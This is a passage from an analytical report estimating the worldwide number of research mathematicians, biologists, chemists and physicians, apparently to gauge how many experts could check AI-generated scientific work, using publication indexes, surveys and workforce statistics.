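| Others | 1,600 | 160 | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 120 |

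The lists are the same length as before but share 120 names instead of 60. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000, half the true number. The blog Healthcare Economist describes the same error in counting birds. If fat, old birds are easier to catch, the same ones turn up twice and the estimate is too low.

Applying the formula to each group separately fixes the problem in this example. It gives 240 × 180 / 108 = 400 prominent people and 160 × 120 / 12 = 1,600 others. In practice, an analyst could group people by number of papers. The estimate for the less prominent group would be imprecise, though, because it depends on only 12 shared names.

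The lists can also be linked directly, for instance if the journal invites conference speakers to submit papers. The Center on Human Trafficking Research & Outreach at the University of Georgia gives the example of school enrolment and vaccination records, which overlap heavily where schools require vaccination. The extra overlap from such links also makes the estimate too low.

Other errors make the estimate too high. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) examines the effect of typing errors that hide matches between lists of patients. If an analyst missed 10 of the 60 shared names because of different spellings, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,400. Using lists from different years also raises the estimate, because people who joined or left in between can appear on only one of them.

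Capture–recapture also misses people who had no chance of being on either list. For example, an industrial chemist whose employer forbids both papers and talks does not affect n1, n2 or m.

### Authors and researchers worldwide

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, instead bases its researcher counts on national surveys of organisations that do research and development (R&D), including businesses (Our World in Data, 2026). The counts are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their working time on research count as one.

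UNESCO reported 7,758,900 researchers worldwide in 2013. Its 2021 science report put growth between 2014 and 2018 at 13.7%, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). Applying that growth to the 2013 figure gives about 8.8 million researchers in 2018. At the same rate, the total would have reached about 10.7 million in 2024. UNESCO's series of researchers per million people now runs to 2024, according to Our World in Data, so an analyst could multiply each country's latest rate by its population instead of extrapolating.

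| Worldwide count | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO researchers, 2013 (full-time equivalents) | 7.8 million | Measured |
| UNESCO researchers, 2018 (full-time equivalents) | 8.8 million | Modelled |
| Scopus author profiles, 1996–2011 | 15.2 million | Measured |
| All R&D staff, 2014–2018 (full-time equivalents) | 14.3 million | Measured, with some gaps filled by estimates |
| People whose main work is R&D | 35 million | Modelled |
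| People whose main or secondary work is R&D | 97 million | Modelled |

The number of author profiles in Scopus is nearly twice UNESCO's count of researchers, mainly because the two figures measure different things. The Scopus figure includes everyone who published at least once in 16 years, even if they had died or changed careers by the end. It includes students and physicians who wrote a single paper, and some people appear in it twice. UNESCO's figure covers one year and counts part-time researchers as fractions, but it includes company researchers who never publish.

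Even counts from the same database are hard to compare. Finocchi and colleagues counted 15.8 million Scopus authors for the 30 years to 2020, barely more than Ioannidis and colleagues had found for the 16 years to 2011. The number of authors grew quickly over that time, so the later total should be much larger. Scopus may have merged duplicate profiles between the two counts, or the two teams may have kept different profiles.

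The last three rows of the table come from Ayan, Haak and Ginther's *How many researchers are there in the world?* (2021). Their figure of 14.3 million is based on UNESCO data but includes technicians, managers and clerical staff, so it is not a count of researchers. They reached 35 million by taking an American survey of graduates' work and extending the result to other countries based on levels of education. They call this a thought experiment. It assumes that graduates elsewhere are about as likely to do research as American graduates, which is doubtful in countries that spend little on research.

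The survey count also depends heavily on whether people are asked about their main work or about any R&D they do. In 2017, 3.4 million American graduates said that R&D was their main work, while 20.8 million reported doing some R&D. UNESCO's figure for American researchers in 2013 was 1.3 million. Ayan and colleagues note that the American part of UNESCO's R&D staff data was extrapolated from a baseline about 20 years old, so the employer-based figures are not necessarily more accurate.

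The figures of 35 and 97 million are far too broad for estimating a judging pool, since they include many people who do routine development work. Recent authors are a better starting point in fields where experts publish. In Scopus data, China had 1,710 authors per million inhabitants in 2024 and Brazil had 932, according to Toledo (2025), writing for the Brazilian news agency Agência FAPESP. With populations of about 1.4 billion and 210 million, that is roughly 2.4 million authors in China and 200,000 in Brazil.

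### Experts who do not publish

Publication records work best for academic scientists, but they still miss those who published nothing in the period counted. According to *Research productivity* (2018), 86.2% of Italian university scientists had at least one publication between 2004 and 2008. The share was 94.5% for assistant professors in chemistry but only 64.7% for those in civil engineering.

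Industrial scientists are harder to count. Ayan and colleagues report that about 14% of American doctorate holders whose main work was R&D had no publication in Web of Science between 1990 and 2017. But doctorate holders are only about a tenth of the Americans who do mainly R&D. Over half of that larger group have no degree above a bachelor's, and two-thirds work in business, so the share who have published is probably much lower. Companies also have reasons to keep their best work secret, so the people missing from publication records may include those who know most about a manufacturing process or an unreleased drug.

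Clinicians can become experts by treating patients, without publishing anything. A count of published authors can therefore leave out a surgeon who has performed an operation 2,000 times but include a junior doctor who helped with one case report.

Practising lawyers mostly write contracts, opinions and court filings, which these databases do not index. They also cover legal scholarship unevenly, because they concentrate on articles in international journals, while much legal writing appears in books or concerns one country's law.

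Most engineers, including software engineers, produce designs, working systems and code rather than papers. DBLP lists 840,000 people with three or more recent papers, which is a reasonable first count of those who might judge computer science research. But it is a poor guide to how many people could review a change to a large payment system, since most people who maintain such systems have no reason to write papers.

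## Mathematicians

Publication counts work better for mathematics than for most fields, because research mathematicians normally publish their results and decades of work have gone into matching papers to people in two specialist indexes, MathSciNet and zbMATH Open. There is no worldwide register of mathematicians to count from instead. The International Mathematical Union tried to build a directory in 2005 but abandoned it because of copyright and privacy concerns and inadequate search technology, according to *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014).

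The American Mathematical Society (AMS) runs MathSciNet, and its cataloguers try to match the name on each new paper to an author already in the database. Common names make this hard. AMS's *Who wrote that?* (2015) cites 87 authors called Li Li, of whom staff had verified 30. The editors of zbMATH Open had to divide 1,529 documents by "Wang, Wei" among 366 people. Mistakes remain in both indexes, but they are probably rarer than in general databases, which rely more on software.

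### How many authors MathSciNet lists

*Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research* (Grossman, 2002) covers the whole database, from 1940 to about 1999. The database listed 337,454 authors, of whom about 192,000 had published in the 1990s. Only 10,000 had published in the 1940s, so the number publishing in a decade grew by about 6% a year over the half-century. Growth had slowed to about 3% a year by the end.

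Agustín-Aquino, a mathematician in Oaxaca, Mexico, wanted to update this work but did not have the full data. MathSciNet gives every author a number, so he tried random numbers from a range of 899,000 and checked which ones led to a real profile. Of the first 500 numbers, 343 did. If that share holds across the range, there are about 617,000 profiles (899,000 × 343 / 500). The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 580,000 to 653,000.

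He kept going until he had 401 valid profiles, then estimated the total another way. In his sample, 64.1% of authors had published their first paper before 2005. He took the 2005 figure of 334,000 authors from a survey Grossman published that year and divided it by 64.1% to get 521,000.

The second estimate is probably too low because the figure of 334,000 appears to date from before 2005. Grossman had already counted slightly more authors than that in data ending about 1999, and because the database was growing, the count should not have fallen by 2005. In the sample, 202 of the 401 authors (50.4%) started before 2000. Dividing 334,000 by that share gives 663,000, which is much closer to the first estimate.

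### Missing newcomers

Even 617,000 may be too low. Agustín-Aquino chose his range because many MathSciNet author numbers have six digits, so he could not have drawn anyone with a longer number. If MathSciNet numbers authors roughly in the order it adds them, the people he missed are mostly recent authors.

His data suggest that this happened. The sample includes 55 people who first published between 2000 and 2004, or 11 a year, and 144 who first published between 2005 and 2025, or about 7 a year. A fall of more than a third in new authors is hard to believe. In *How do mathematicians publish?*, Hulek and Teschke found that the number of people publishing mathematics each year had grown much faster than the number of publications. Hulek is editor-in-chief of zbMATH Open and Teschke is its managing editor, and they used its full index as of June 2023.

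The sample looks sound for authors who started before 2000. It implies about 311,000 of them, only 8% below Grossman's count of 337,454. If newcomers had kept arriving after 2004 at the rate of the previous five years, there would be about 134,000 more profiles than the sample implies, for a total of about 750,000. This figure is modelled, but it is a better starting point than 617,000 for counting people working now.

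The zbMATH Open figures also suggest a larger total. Hulek and Teschke analysed 671,513 authors with at least one citation, and the index includes many others with none. Their chart of authors by number of publications has a scale that ends at 600,000, so at most 600,000 authors have exactly one publication. These make up 44% of all authors, which limits the index to about 1.4 million authors. zbMATH Open covers somewhat different literature from MathSciNet, so their totals may differ.

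### How many papers they have written

Most authors in both indexes have written very little mathematics.

| | MathSciNet to 1999 | MathSciNet sample, 2026 | zbMATH Open, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with one paper | 42.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Median number of papers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean number of papers | 6.9 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Ninth decile (a tenth of authors have at least this many) | 17 | 28.8 | – |

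The first column comes from Grossman's work, with the ninth decile as Agustín-Aquino quotes it. In those data, about 70% of authors had fewer than five papers, while eight people had more than 500 each. The mean of such a skewed distribution is typically far above the median, so it describes an ordinary author poorly.

Agustín-Aquino concludes that the share of one-paper authors has fallen since Grossman's survey. The 95% range for his figure is 27.8% to 37.0%, so chance does not explain the difference. An undercount of newcomers might explain it, because they have had little time to write a second paper. The zbMATH Open figure, which comes from the full index rather than a sample, is 44%, almost the same as Grossman's. I therefore do not treat the fall as established.

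Agustín-Aquino attributes the rise in the ninth decile for the whole sample to longer careers, since people who were already publishing in Grossman's time have had two more decades to add papers. Authors who started in 2000 or later have a ninth decile of 18.2, close to the old figure.

### Why the profiles are not a headcount of mathematicians

Like MathSciNet, zbMATH Open lists authors who have died, and it indexes publications as far back as 1755, according to *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library* (2024).

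Many living people with profiles in the index never became research mathematicians. Hulek and Teschke mention students who left after one paper and people who had longer research careers but moved into applications that the index does not cover. At least 40% of the profiles in Agustín-Aquino's sample had no citing authors. An uncited author may still be a competent judge, but the profile provides little evidence of it.

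The subjects are also broader than the word "mathematician" suggests. Both indexes use the Mathematics Subject Classification (MSC), which divides mathematics and its applications into broad areas such as number theory and fluid mechanics. Agustín-Aquino assigned each author to the area in which they had published most. These were the commonest, with a few smaller ones for comparison:

| Main area | Share of sampled authors |
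|---|---|
| Operations research and mathematical programming | 8.5% |
| Statistics | 6.5% |
| Computer science | 6.0% |
| Information and communication theory | 5.2% |
| Biology and other natural sciences | 4.7% |
| Numerical analysis | 4.7% |
| Quantum theory | 4.7% |
| Combinatorics | 3.7% |
| Partial differential equations | 3.0% |
| Number theory | 1.8% |

The first three account for 21% of the sample. Seven of the 401 people are in number theory, too few to estimate the field's size reliably.

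Applied areas probably have so many authors partly because each paper lists more of them. Hulek and Teschke found that papers in optimisation, numerical analysis and computer science now average more than four authors, compared with about 2.2 in topology and geometry or in number theory and algebra. The growth in authors is less extreme when people with few papers are left out. Hulek and Teschke suspect that many of the extra people are co-authors who appear only a few times.

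Agustín-Aquino instead uses the same list to argue that identifying the profession with a few prestigious areas of pure mathematics is misleading. That is fair when counting who does mathematics, but a specialist in scheduling deliveries usually cannot judge a new proof about prime numbers. An estimate for AI oversight therefore needs both a count of everyone active in the indexed areas and a narrower count of people who mainly prove theorems.

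*The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) supports using proof to distinguish mathematicians from physicists. It argues that mathematicians insist on proving their statements, while physicists may accept a result once they are confident enough that it is true. It finds this difference even within mathematical physics, where both groups study the same questions. Some people classified under quantum theory prove theorems and others do not, so a person's MSC area is only a rough guide to whether they are a mathematician.

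Half of the sampled authors had published in only one MSC area, and 70% in no more than two. One had published in 18. Among those with at least two papers, 13% had published in six or more areas, up from 5% in Grossman's survey. These authors may be able to judge a wider range of work, though each area is so broad that publishing in it does not imply knowing all of it.

### From profiles to active researchers

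Here an active research mathematician is someone whose main work is proving theorems and who has at least three papers in the index, including at least one from the past five years. The five-year period allows for slow publishing. In the 1990s, the average author in Grossman's data published about one paper every two years. The AMS (2015) argues that quality matters more than rate in judging a mathematician's research.

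| Step | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author profiles | 617,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | Modelled |
| Share with at least three papers | 50% | 50% | 60% | Measured (sample) |
| Share of those who published in the past five years | 30% | 50% | 65% | Assumed |
| **Active authors in all areas** | 93,000 | 188,000 | 293,000 | Modelled |
| Share who mainly prove theorems | 25% | 33% | 40% | Assumed |
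| **Active research mathematicians** | 23,000 | 62,000 | 117,000 | Modelled |

In Agustín-Aquino's sample, the deciles place the share with at least three papers between 50% and 60%. The central estimate uses 50% because the sample omits newcomers, who would lower the share.

Estimating how many of these mathematicians published recently is the weakest step, because the sample does not record when people last published. In Grossman's data, 57% of all authors had published in the most recent decade. The share for the last five years would be lower, but people with three or more papers are more likely than one-paper authors to still be working. Half is a reasonable estimate, with a deliberately wide range.

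**Mainly proving theorems.** Agustín-Aquino lists only areas with more than 1% of the sample. Six of these areas, with 15% of the authors in total, consist largely of theorems: combinatorics, partial differential equations, ordinary differential equations, probability, number theory and operator theory. Another 21% of authors belong to smaller areas or have no recorded area. This remainder must include algebraic geometry, topology and group theory, which are not on the list. If half of the remainder proves theorems, the total share is about 25%, and if nearly all of it does, about 36%. The high figure of 40% allows for numerical analysts and mathematical physicists who also publish proofs.

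This last step applies the mix of areas among all profiles to people with three or more recent papers. Occasional co-authors seem to be most common in applied areas, so the true share among regular authors may be higher than the share used in the table.

### Checking the result against other counts

The yearly figures from zbMATH Open are the most useful check because they include only people who published that year. Hulek and Teschke chart these figures without giving the numbers, but the top of each chart's scale is an upper limit. The scale for all active authors ends at 180,000. The scale for those with more than two career publications ends at 200,000, but that chart adds up ten groups of areas and counts some people more than once. Hulek and Teschke say such repetition adds about 20% to the total for all authors. Removing the same proportion here lowers the limit to about 167,000. The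 limit for those with more than nine publications is about 117,000.

A five-year count should be larger than a one-year count, so the central estimate of 188,000 active authors fits these limits. The low estimate of 93,000 looks doubtful unless the charts have a lot of empty space at the top.

University posts provide a check that does not depend on papers. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* gives an estimate of 25,632 mathematics faculty at American colleges and universities in 2017. If a third of them did research and the United States had 25% of the world's research mathematicians, there would be about 34,000 worldwide. If half did research and the American share were 10%, there would be about 128,000. All four shares are assumptions. The resulting range is nearly the same as the table's, which is reassuring but does not narrow the estimate.

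Counting only posts in mathematics departments would miss many people. Grcar (2011), in *Mathematics Turned Inside Out*, found that American research universities had more mathematics faculty outside their mathematics departments than inside, and that the faculty outside did most of the mathematics research. He defined mathematics broadly, and the faculty outside were interested in its most heavily published areas. His finding therefore affects the count of active authors in all areas much more than the count of people who mainly prove theorems.

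Membership counts from learned societies can overstate the number of researchers, since members need not do research. The American Mathematical Society's undated page *What Do Mathematicians Do?* gives more than 35,800 individual members for the four leading American societies, plus at least 10,000 students and others. The first figure is close to the 38,500 employed people with American doctorates in mathematics or statistics, but many of the societies' members earned their doctorates abroad, and many mathematicians belong to none of the four.

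The Mathematics Genealogy Project records who earned doctorates in mathematics and who supervised them. In *Progress Studies in Mathematics*, virginica uses it to chart the number of new doctorates each year since 1961, but warns that all sources are incomplete, especially outside the United States. An estimate of the number of mathematicians based on these records would undercount those in countries the project covers poorly.

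A list of people who recently posted mathematics papers on arXiv, the website where many mathematicians share work before publication, would be more current. It would include newcomers whose first papers are not yet in the indexes. No one seems to have published a count of these people.

A figure of 80,000 professional mathematicians worldwide is often repeated, but no original count or method for it is known. It is within the range for research mathematicians and below the low estimate for active authors in all areas, so it is plausible as a count of people who mainly prove theorems. It should not count as independent evidence, because nobody can check what it includes.

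### The estimate and how to narrow it

The central estimate is about 60,000 active research mathematicians, with a low estimate of 25,000 and a high estimate of 120,000. The central estimate for everyone active in the areas that the indexes cover, including statistics and operations research, is about 190,000, with a range of 90,000 to 290,000. The low figures are less likely than the high ones, given the zbMATH Open charts and the size of the American faculty.

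The easiest improvement would be to look up the latest paper by each of the 200 to 240 people in Agustín-Aquino's sample who have at least three papers. That would measure the share still active to within about seven percentage points. The assumed range of 30% to 65% gives 37,000 to 80,000 research mathematicians when every other step is at its central value. A measured share of 50% would narrow that range to between 53,000 and 71,000. Extending the sample to author numbers with more than six digits would show how many newcomers it missed.

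The data behind the zbMATH Open charts are also public, as *How do mathematicians publish?* (2023). The file gives the number of active authors each year in each group of areas, so an analyst could replace the limits read from the charts with actual counts. These counts would also give a better estimate of the share who mainly prove theorems, because number theory and algebra, topology and geometry, and several kinds of analysis are grouped separately from optimisation and statistics. The analyst would still have to decide which groups to include, and for mathematical physics the answer would vary by author.

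## Biologists and chemists

The count of mathematicians could start from papers because research mathematicians normally publish. But many biologists and chemists work for companies that publish little, so surveys of people are a better starting point for counting them. The American surveys are the most useful because they record the field of each person's doctorate and the kind of work they do now.

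American universities awarded 9,700 research doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences in 2024 and 3,031 in chemistry, according to NCSES. Its Survey of Doctorate Recipients shows how many people with such degrees had jobs in the United States in 2023:

| Field of doctorate | New doctorates, 2024 | People with jobs, 2023 | Mainly in R&D | In business or industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 1,125 | 20,300 | 9,650 | 43% |
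| Microbiology and immunology | 1,092 | 25,400 | 12,200 | 52% |
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 926 | 29,700 | 13,900 | 53% |
| Genetics and genomics | 451 | 9,550 | 4,500 | 45% |
| Molecular biology | 872 | 32,400, with cell biology | 13,800, with cell biology | 52% |
| Cell and developmental biology | 220 | In the row above | In the row above | – |
| **All biology** | 9,700 | 208,850 | 95,400 | 47% |
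| **Chemistry, except biochemistry** | 3,031 | 69,150 | 28,900 | 60% |

All of these figures are measured, and the 2023 figures come from a sample. The survey's broad life sciences category covers 235,050 employed people. The biology row excludes the 17,050 in agricultural and food sciences and the 9,150 in natural resources because NCSES counts new doctorates in those fields separately.

The 220 doctorates in cell and developmental biology are a poor guide to the size of that subfield. Awards under this label fell 64% from 607 in 2014. Some of the fall is probably due to relabelling, as in mathematics. When NCSES changed its field codes in 2021, doctorates in cell and developmental biology fell by 144 in a year, while those in molecular biology rose by 165.

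The number of postdoctoral researchers also suggests a larger subfield. American institutions had 1,532 in cell biology and anatomy in 2024, according to NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields*. At 220 doctorates a year, it would take about seven years to produce that many. Few people stay in such posts that long, so many of the 1,532 must have trained abroad or earned doctorates classified under other fields.

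### Who does research in the United States

NCSES asked people which two activities took up most of their working hours. R&D came first for 95,400 biologists and 28,900 chemists, and first or second for 133,350 biologists and 42,350 chemists.

| First or second activity | Biology | Chemistry | Mathematics and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 64% | 61% | 59% |
| Management, sales or administration | 50% | 46% | 27% |
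| Teaching | 22% | 22% | 45% |

The narrower count leaves out professors who spend more hours teaching than doing research, although some may be excellent judges. The wider one includes company managers who still do some research but spend most of the week on budgets. The narrower count is the better starting point for frontier-level work, with the wider one as a reasonable upper limit.

Half of the biologists had management, sales or administration as one of their two main activities, nearly twice the share among mathematicians. Running a laboratory involves hiring, budgets and supervision, so a senior biologist may know the literature well but no longer do experiments. Two-thirds of the 235,050 people in the life sciences had held their doctorates for more than ten years, according to NCSES, and would have had to learn any method introduced since their training at work.

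**Postdoctoral researchers.** American institutions had 20,234 postdoctoral researchers in biological and biomedical sciences in 2024 and 3,471 in chemistry. The survey already counts those with American doctorates, so only those with foreign doctorates need to be added. Assuming they make up half of each group, that adds about 10,100 biologists and 1,700 chemists.

This correction still leaves out professors and company scientists with foreign doctorates. It also leaves out biologists in medical departments. NCSES counts another 17,919 postdoctoral researchers under clinical medicine, including 1,595 in cancer research, and some of them do laboratory biology.

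In 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, supported 50,043 principal investigators, the people who lead funded projects. CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026) reports this figure from a study led by Yale University researchers. The total rose from 41,357 in 2016 to 52,137 in 2024, then fell by 4% in 2025.

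The number of grants would be a worse measure because one person can hold several and several people can share one. NIH made 55,394 awards in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), 11% more than the number of investigators.

The investigators should not be added to the 95,400 biologists either, because many are already in that total and others are physicians or work outside biology. Their number is more useful as a count of people whom NIH reviewers have recently trusted to lead a project. That count may keep falling. New and renewed research project grants fell by 20.5% in 2025. The number of investigators fell much less, probably because most were still in the middle of multi-year grants. A biologist who loses a grant can still judge a colleague's work, but may have to leave research if no other funding arrives.

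### Scientists in companies

Business or industry employs 41,800 of the 69,150 chemists and about 99,000 of the 208,850 biologists, according to NCSES. The business or industry share is 63% in organic chemistry and 60% in immunology, but 27% in the combined group of epidemiology, ecology and population biology.

Not all of these people do research. NCSES publishes the breakdowns by sector and by research activity separately, so the number doing research in industry has to be estimated. One simple method is to assume that the research share is the same in every sector, which gives about 17,500 chemists and 45,000 biologists doing mainly R&D in business or industry.

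The assumption holds well for all fields together. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers* lists R&D as the main activity of 39% of those in business or industry and 38% of those in education. Chemistry could differ from that average. The business group also includes nonprofit research institutes, which employ about 15% of the group's researchers across all fields and whose staff often publish.

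Among doctorate holders working in R&D, 4% of those at for-profit companies did mainly basic research, compared with 51% of those at universities and four-year colleges. At the companies, 44% worked mainly on experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes. This work is often secret, so a chemist who knows why a reaction fails in a large reactor may never have written a paper about it.

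An author count would miss many of these people. If, for example, half of the industrial researchers had published nothing in the past five years, the count would miss nearly 9,000 of the 28,900 research chemists (30%) and about 23,000 of the 95,400 research biologists (24%). Ayan and colleagues found that about 14% of doctorate holders in R&D had no indexed paper between 1990 and 2017. The share with no paper in the past five years could still be higher, because a scientist could have published once as a student and never again.

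Patents could supply some of the missing names. The US patent office granted 326,000 patents for inventions in 2024, and businesses received 85% of those that went to American applicants, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). An analyst could add the inventors named on patents in a speciality to the list of its recent authors, then remove duplicates. This would still miss anyone whose employer prefers trade secrets to patents, and the many industrial scientists who support a project without being named as inventors.

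### China, Europe and India

Comparable surveys of biologists and chemists in other countries are hard to find, and most international figures combine all of science and engineering.

| | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering doctorates in a year | 45,000 (2023) | 53,000 (2022) | – | – |
| Share of science and engineering papers, 2024 | 12% | 31% | – | 7% |
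| Share of papers in the top 5% of journals, 2022 | About 25% | Over 35% | About 25% | – |

The first two rows come from the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation. The third comes from ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank.

The paper shares suggest that China has 2.6 times as many researchers as the United States, but the doctorates suggest a much lower ratio. China awarded 8,153 science and engineering doctorates in 2001, of which 2,655 were in the physical and biological sciences, according to the National Science Board's *Earned S&E doctoral degree, by selected region, country/economy, and field* (2006). The science and engineering total then grew by about 9% a year until 2022. If the physical and biological sciences kept the same share, China now awards about 17,000 doctorates a year in them, slightly more than the United States.

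If the yearly number of new doctorates grows 9% a year and careers last 35 years, China's total is only about 11 times the yearly number, or 185,000 people. The United States has about 350,000 employed people with American doctorates in the same sciences. By this measure, China has about half as many as the United States, not 2.6 times as many.

The two comparisons differ about fivefold, but neither is necessarily wrong. Doctoral students and researchers without doctorates also write papers, and some Chinese scientists were trained abroad. Researchers in one country may also publish more papers each. Which comparison to use depends on whether a judge needs a doctorate. If so, the paper shares probably overstate China's pool.

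China also recruited a record 42,000 postdoctoral researchers in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2012, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s post-PhD students hit record levels as global talent race heats up* (2025). If these posts last two years on average, China would have about 84,000 postdoctoral researchers in total. The United States had 69,877 across all science, engineering and health fields.

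The table supports only a rough guess for Europe. If the European Union has as many researchers per paper in a leading journal as the United States, it has similar numbers of research biologists and chemists. India's 7% share of papers probably overstates its share in both fields, because 30% of its papers are in computer and information sciences, its largest field.

### A worldwide range

The estimate below divides the American count by an assumed American share of the world's researchers in each field.

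| Step | Biology: low | Central | High | Chemistry: low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with US doctorates | 95,400 | 95,400 | 133,350 | 28,900 | 28,900 | 42,350 | Measured (sample) |
| Foreign-trained postdoctoral researchers | 0 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 0 | 1,700 | 1,700 | Assumed |
| US share of the world | 25% | 18% | 12% | 20% | 12% | 8% | Assumed |
| **Researchers worldwide** | 380,000 | 590,000 | 1,200,000 | 145,000 | 255,000 | 550,000 | Modelled |

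For biology, the assumed American share ranges from 12%, the American share of all science and engineering papers, to 25%, the American share in leading journals. The central figure is near the middle because American research is relatively strong in biology. ITIF reports that China leads in the physical sciences but has not yet overtaken the United States in biomedical fields, which is also why the assumed American shares are lower for chemistry. The 8% is a judgement, as there is no direct measurement.

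This method assumes the rest of the world has the same mix of academic and industrial researchers as the United States. A country with universities but little drug or chemical industry would have fewer experts who don't publish than the method estimates from its papers.

**A check from degrees.** Universities worldwide awarded 50,644 doctorates in the physical and biological sciences in 2002 or the nearest year with data, according to the National Science Board's 2006 table. That year is near the middle of the period when people now working earned their doctorates, so its count can serve as a rough annual average. Thirty-five years at that rate gives about 1.8 million people. In the United States, 35% of employed doctorate holders in these sciences are biologists or chemists who mainly do R&D. The same share worldwide would be about 630,000 people.

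The central estimates for the two fields total 845,000 and the low ones 525,000, so the result of this check falls between them. It is too high in that it includes people who have died or retired early, but it omits countries that did not report and may understate growth since 2002. It gives little support to the high estimates, which total 1.75 million. Reaching that total would require counting many researchers without doctorates.

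These estimates can be checked against an older count of authors in neuroscience, though a recent worldwide count in biology or chemistry would be a better test. One analysis estimated that 128,553 people authored abstracts for the Society for Neuroscience's meetings between 2001 and 2006. The table's method, with the central assumptions for biology, gives about 59,000 neuroscience researchers worldwide today.

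The author count should be larger because it includes people who contributed only once. If neuroscience resembled DBLP, where 54% of authors had at least two papers and 29% had at least three recent ones, between 37,000 and 70,000 of the 128,553 would have been regular authors. The estimate of 59,000 falls within that range, which is encouraging but weak support because the field has changed in twenty years, one society's meetings don't represent the world, and the DBLP shares come from computer science.

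An analyst with access to Scopus or OpenAlex could properly count the researchers in each field by including those with at least three papers in five years. Before comparing this count with the central estimate, the analyst should remove industrial researchers who do not publish from the estimate. In chemistry, an author count 30% below the survey-based estimate would not show that the estimate was wrong, because the estimate includes these researchers.

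### When reading is not enough

A biologist who reads that a compound slows tumour growth has only a description of what happened in a laboratory, whereas a mathematician who reads a complete proof has all the evidence. The biologist can check the statistics and whether the controls were suitable, but cannot tell from the text whether someone mislabelled a sample. If an AI system has proposed the compound and nobody has tested it, there are no results to check.

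Specialists can still reject many bad ideas by reading them. A chemist looking at a proposed five-step synthesis may see that the reagent in the third step would also attack another part of the molecule. An immunologist may know that a proposed drug target has already failed in patients. But a proposal with no such visible flaw is only plausible. The chemist usually has to run the reaction to learn how much product it gives, and the immunologist needs cells, animals or patients to learn whether the drug works.

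Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an AI system produces 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Specialists who read them accept 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. They therefore accept 8 true hypotheses and 27 false ones:

share of accepted hypotheses that are true = 8 / (8 + 27) = 23%

Reading has raised the share of true hypotheses from 10% to 23% and removed nearly two-thirds of the work. But most of the accepted hypotheses are still false, and the readers have rejected two that were true. Adding readers helps only if they know different things, because specialists who learned the same theory will tend to make the same mistake when the theory is wrong.

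Someone then has to test the 35 that remain. If each test takes a researcher three months, one person would need nearly nine years to test them all, but only about five months to read all 100 at a day each. The shortage may therefore be of people who can do the experiments, or of equipment, rather than of people who can assess the ideas. An estimate for biology or chemistry should count the people who can assess ideas separately from those who can test them.

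The people who can do the experiment are hard to identify from records. Written protocols often leave out details that an experienced researcher notices without thinking, such as how healthy cells should look before the next step. Technicians and junior researchers have much of this skill. The figures above omit technicians without doctorates and include laboratory heads who may not have done the procedure for years. A better count would come from asking laboratories that have recently used the method how many of their people can still do it.

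The need for experiments varies within both fields. Software can check whether a proposed molecule breaks the basic rules of chemical bonding, and another biologist can rerun an analysis of published genetic data. These tasks are closer to checking a proof than to running an experiment. But a claim about a drug's long-term effects may take years of observation to check, however many specialists are available. Anyone who reports that experts confirmed an AI system's biological or chemical result should therefore state how many experts there were, how long they took, and whether they repeated the experiment or only read about it.

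## Physicians and physician-scientists

Doctors are easier to count than biologists or chemists because most countries require a licence to practise medicine. But a licence only shows that someone may treat patients. Judging a new biomedical claim takes research skills that many good doctors never need, so an estimate has to filter doctors by specialty and then by research experience.

### Doctors worldwide

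Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues estimate that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 13.1 million to 18.2 million). Their paper, *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (*The Lancet Public Health*, 2026), is part of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health statistics for 204 countries and territories.

The estimate combines 3,888 figures from administrative records, 1,816 from surveys, 96 from scientific papers and 82 from censuses, each for one country in one year. Knight and colleagues first matched the job titles in each source to an international list of occupations, so that "doctor" would mean roughly the same thing everywhere.

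They then adjusted the administrative records to agree with surveys and censuses. *Health worker density*, by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, explains the reason for this step in an earlier edition of the study, which IHME also produced. Registers and payrolls can count a person twice or cover only public hospitals, while surveys and censuses collect answers directly from the population. In 2,636 cases, IHME had both kinds of figure for the same occupation, country and year, and it used these to look for consistent differences.

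A statistical model fills the gaps in three stages:

1. A regression predicts each country's number of doctors per person from its level of development, its health spending and the share of its workers in professional jobs.
2. A second step smooths the differences between those predictions and the data, borrowing information from other years and places.
3. A third step fits the result to the available data, taking into account how reliable each figure is, and produces 250 versions of the estimate. The middle 95% of those versions gives the uncertainty interval.

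The 15.1 million is therefore a modelled figure, and much of its uncertainty comes from large countries. China had 31.7 doctors per 10,000 people (interval 23.7 to 41.7), which in a population of about 1.4 billion is 4.4 million doctors, with a range of 3.3 million to 5.8 million. India's rate of 10.5 per 10,000 gives about 1.5 million, with a range of 0.9 million to 2.5 million.

Surveys also classify people by their main job. A doctor who runs a laboratory full time may appear as a biologist or a university teacher, so the total probably leaves out some of the people best able to judge research.

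The World Health Organization (WHO) bases *National health workforce accounts* (2026) on figures that governments report. The WHO counts more than 70 million health workers of all kinds, according to Anews' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026). Knight and colleagues count 122.1 million. Most of the gap comes from which occupations each count includes. Knight and colleagues include 20, among them personal care workers and psychologists.

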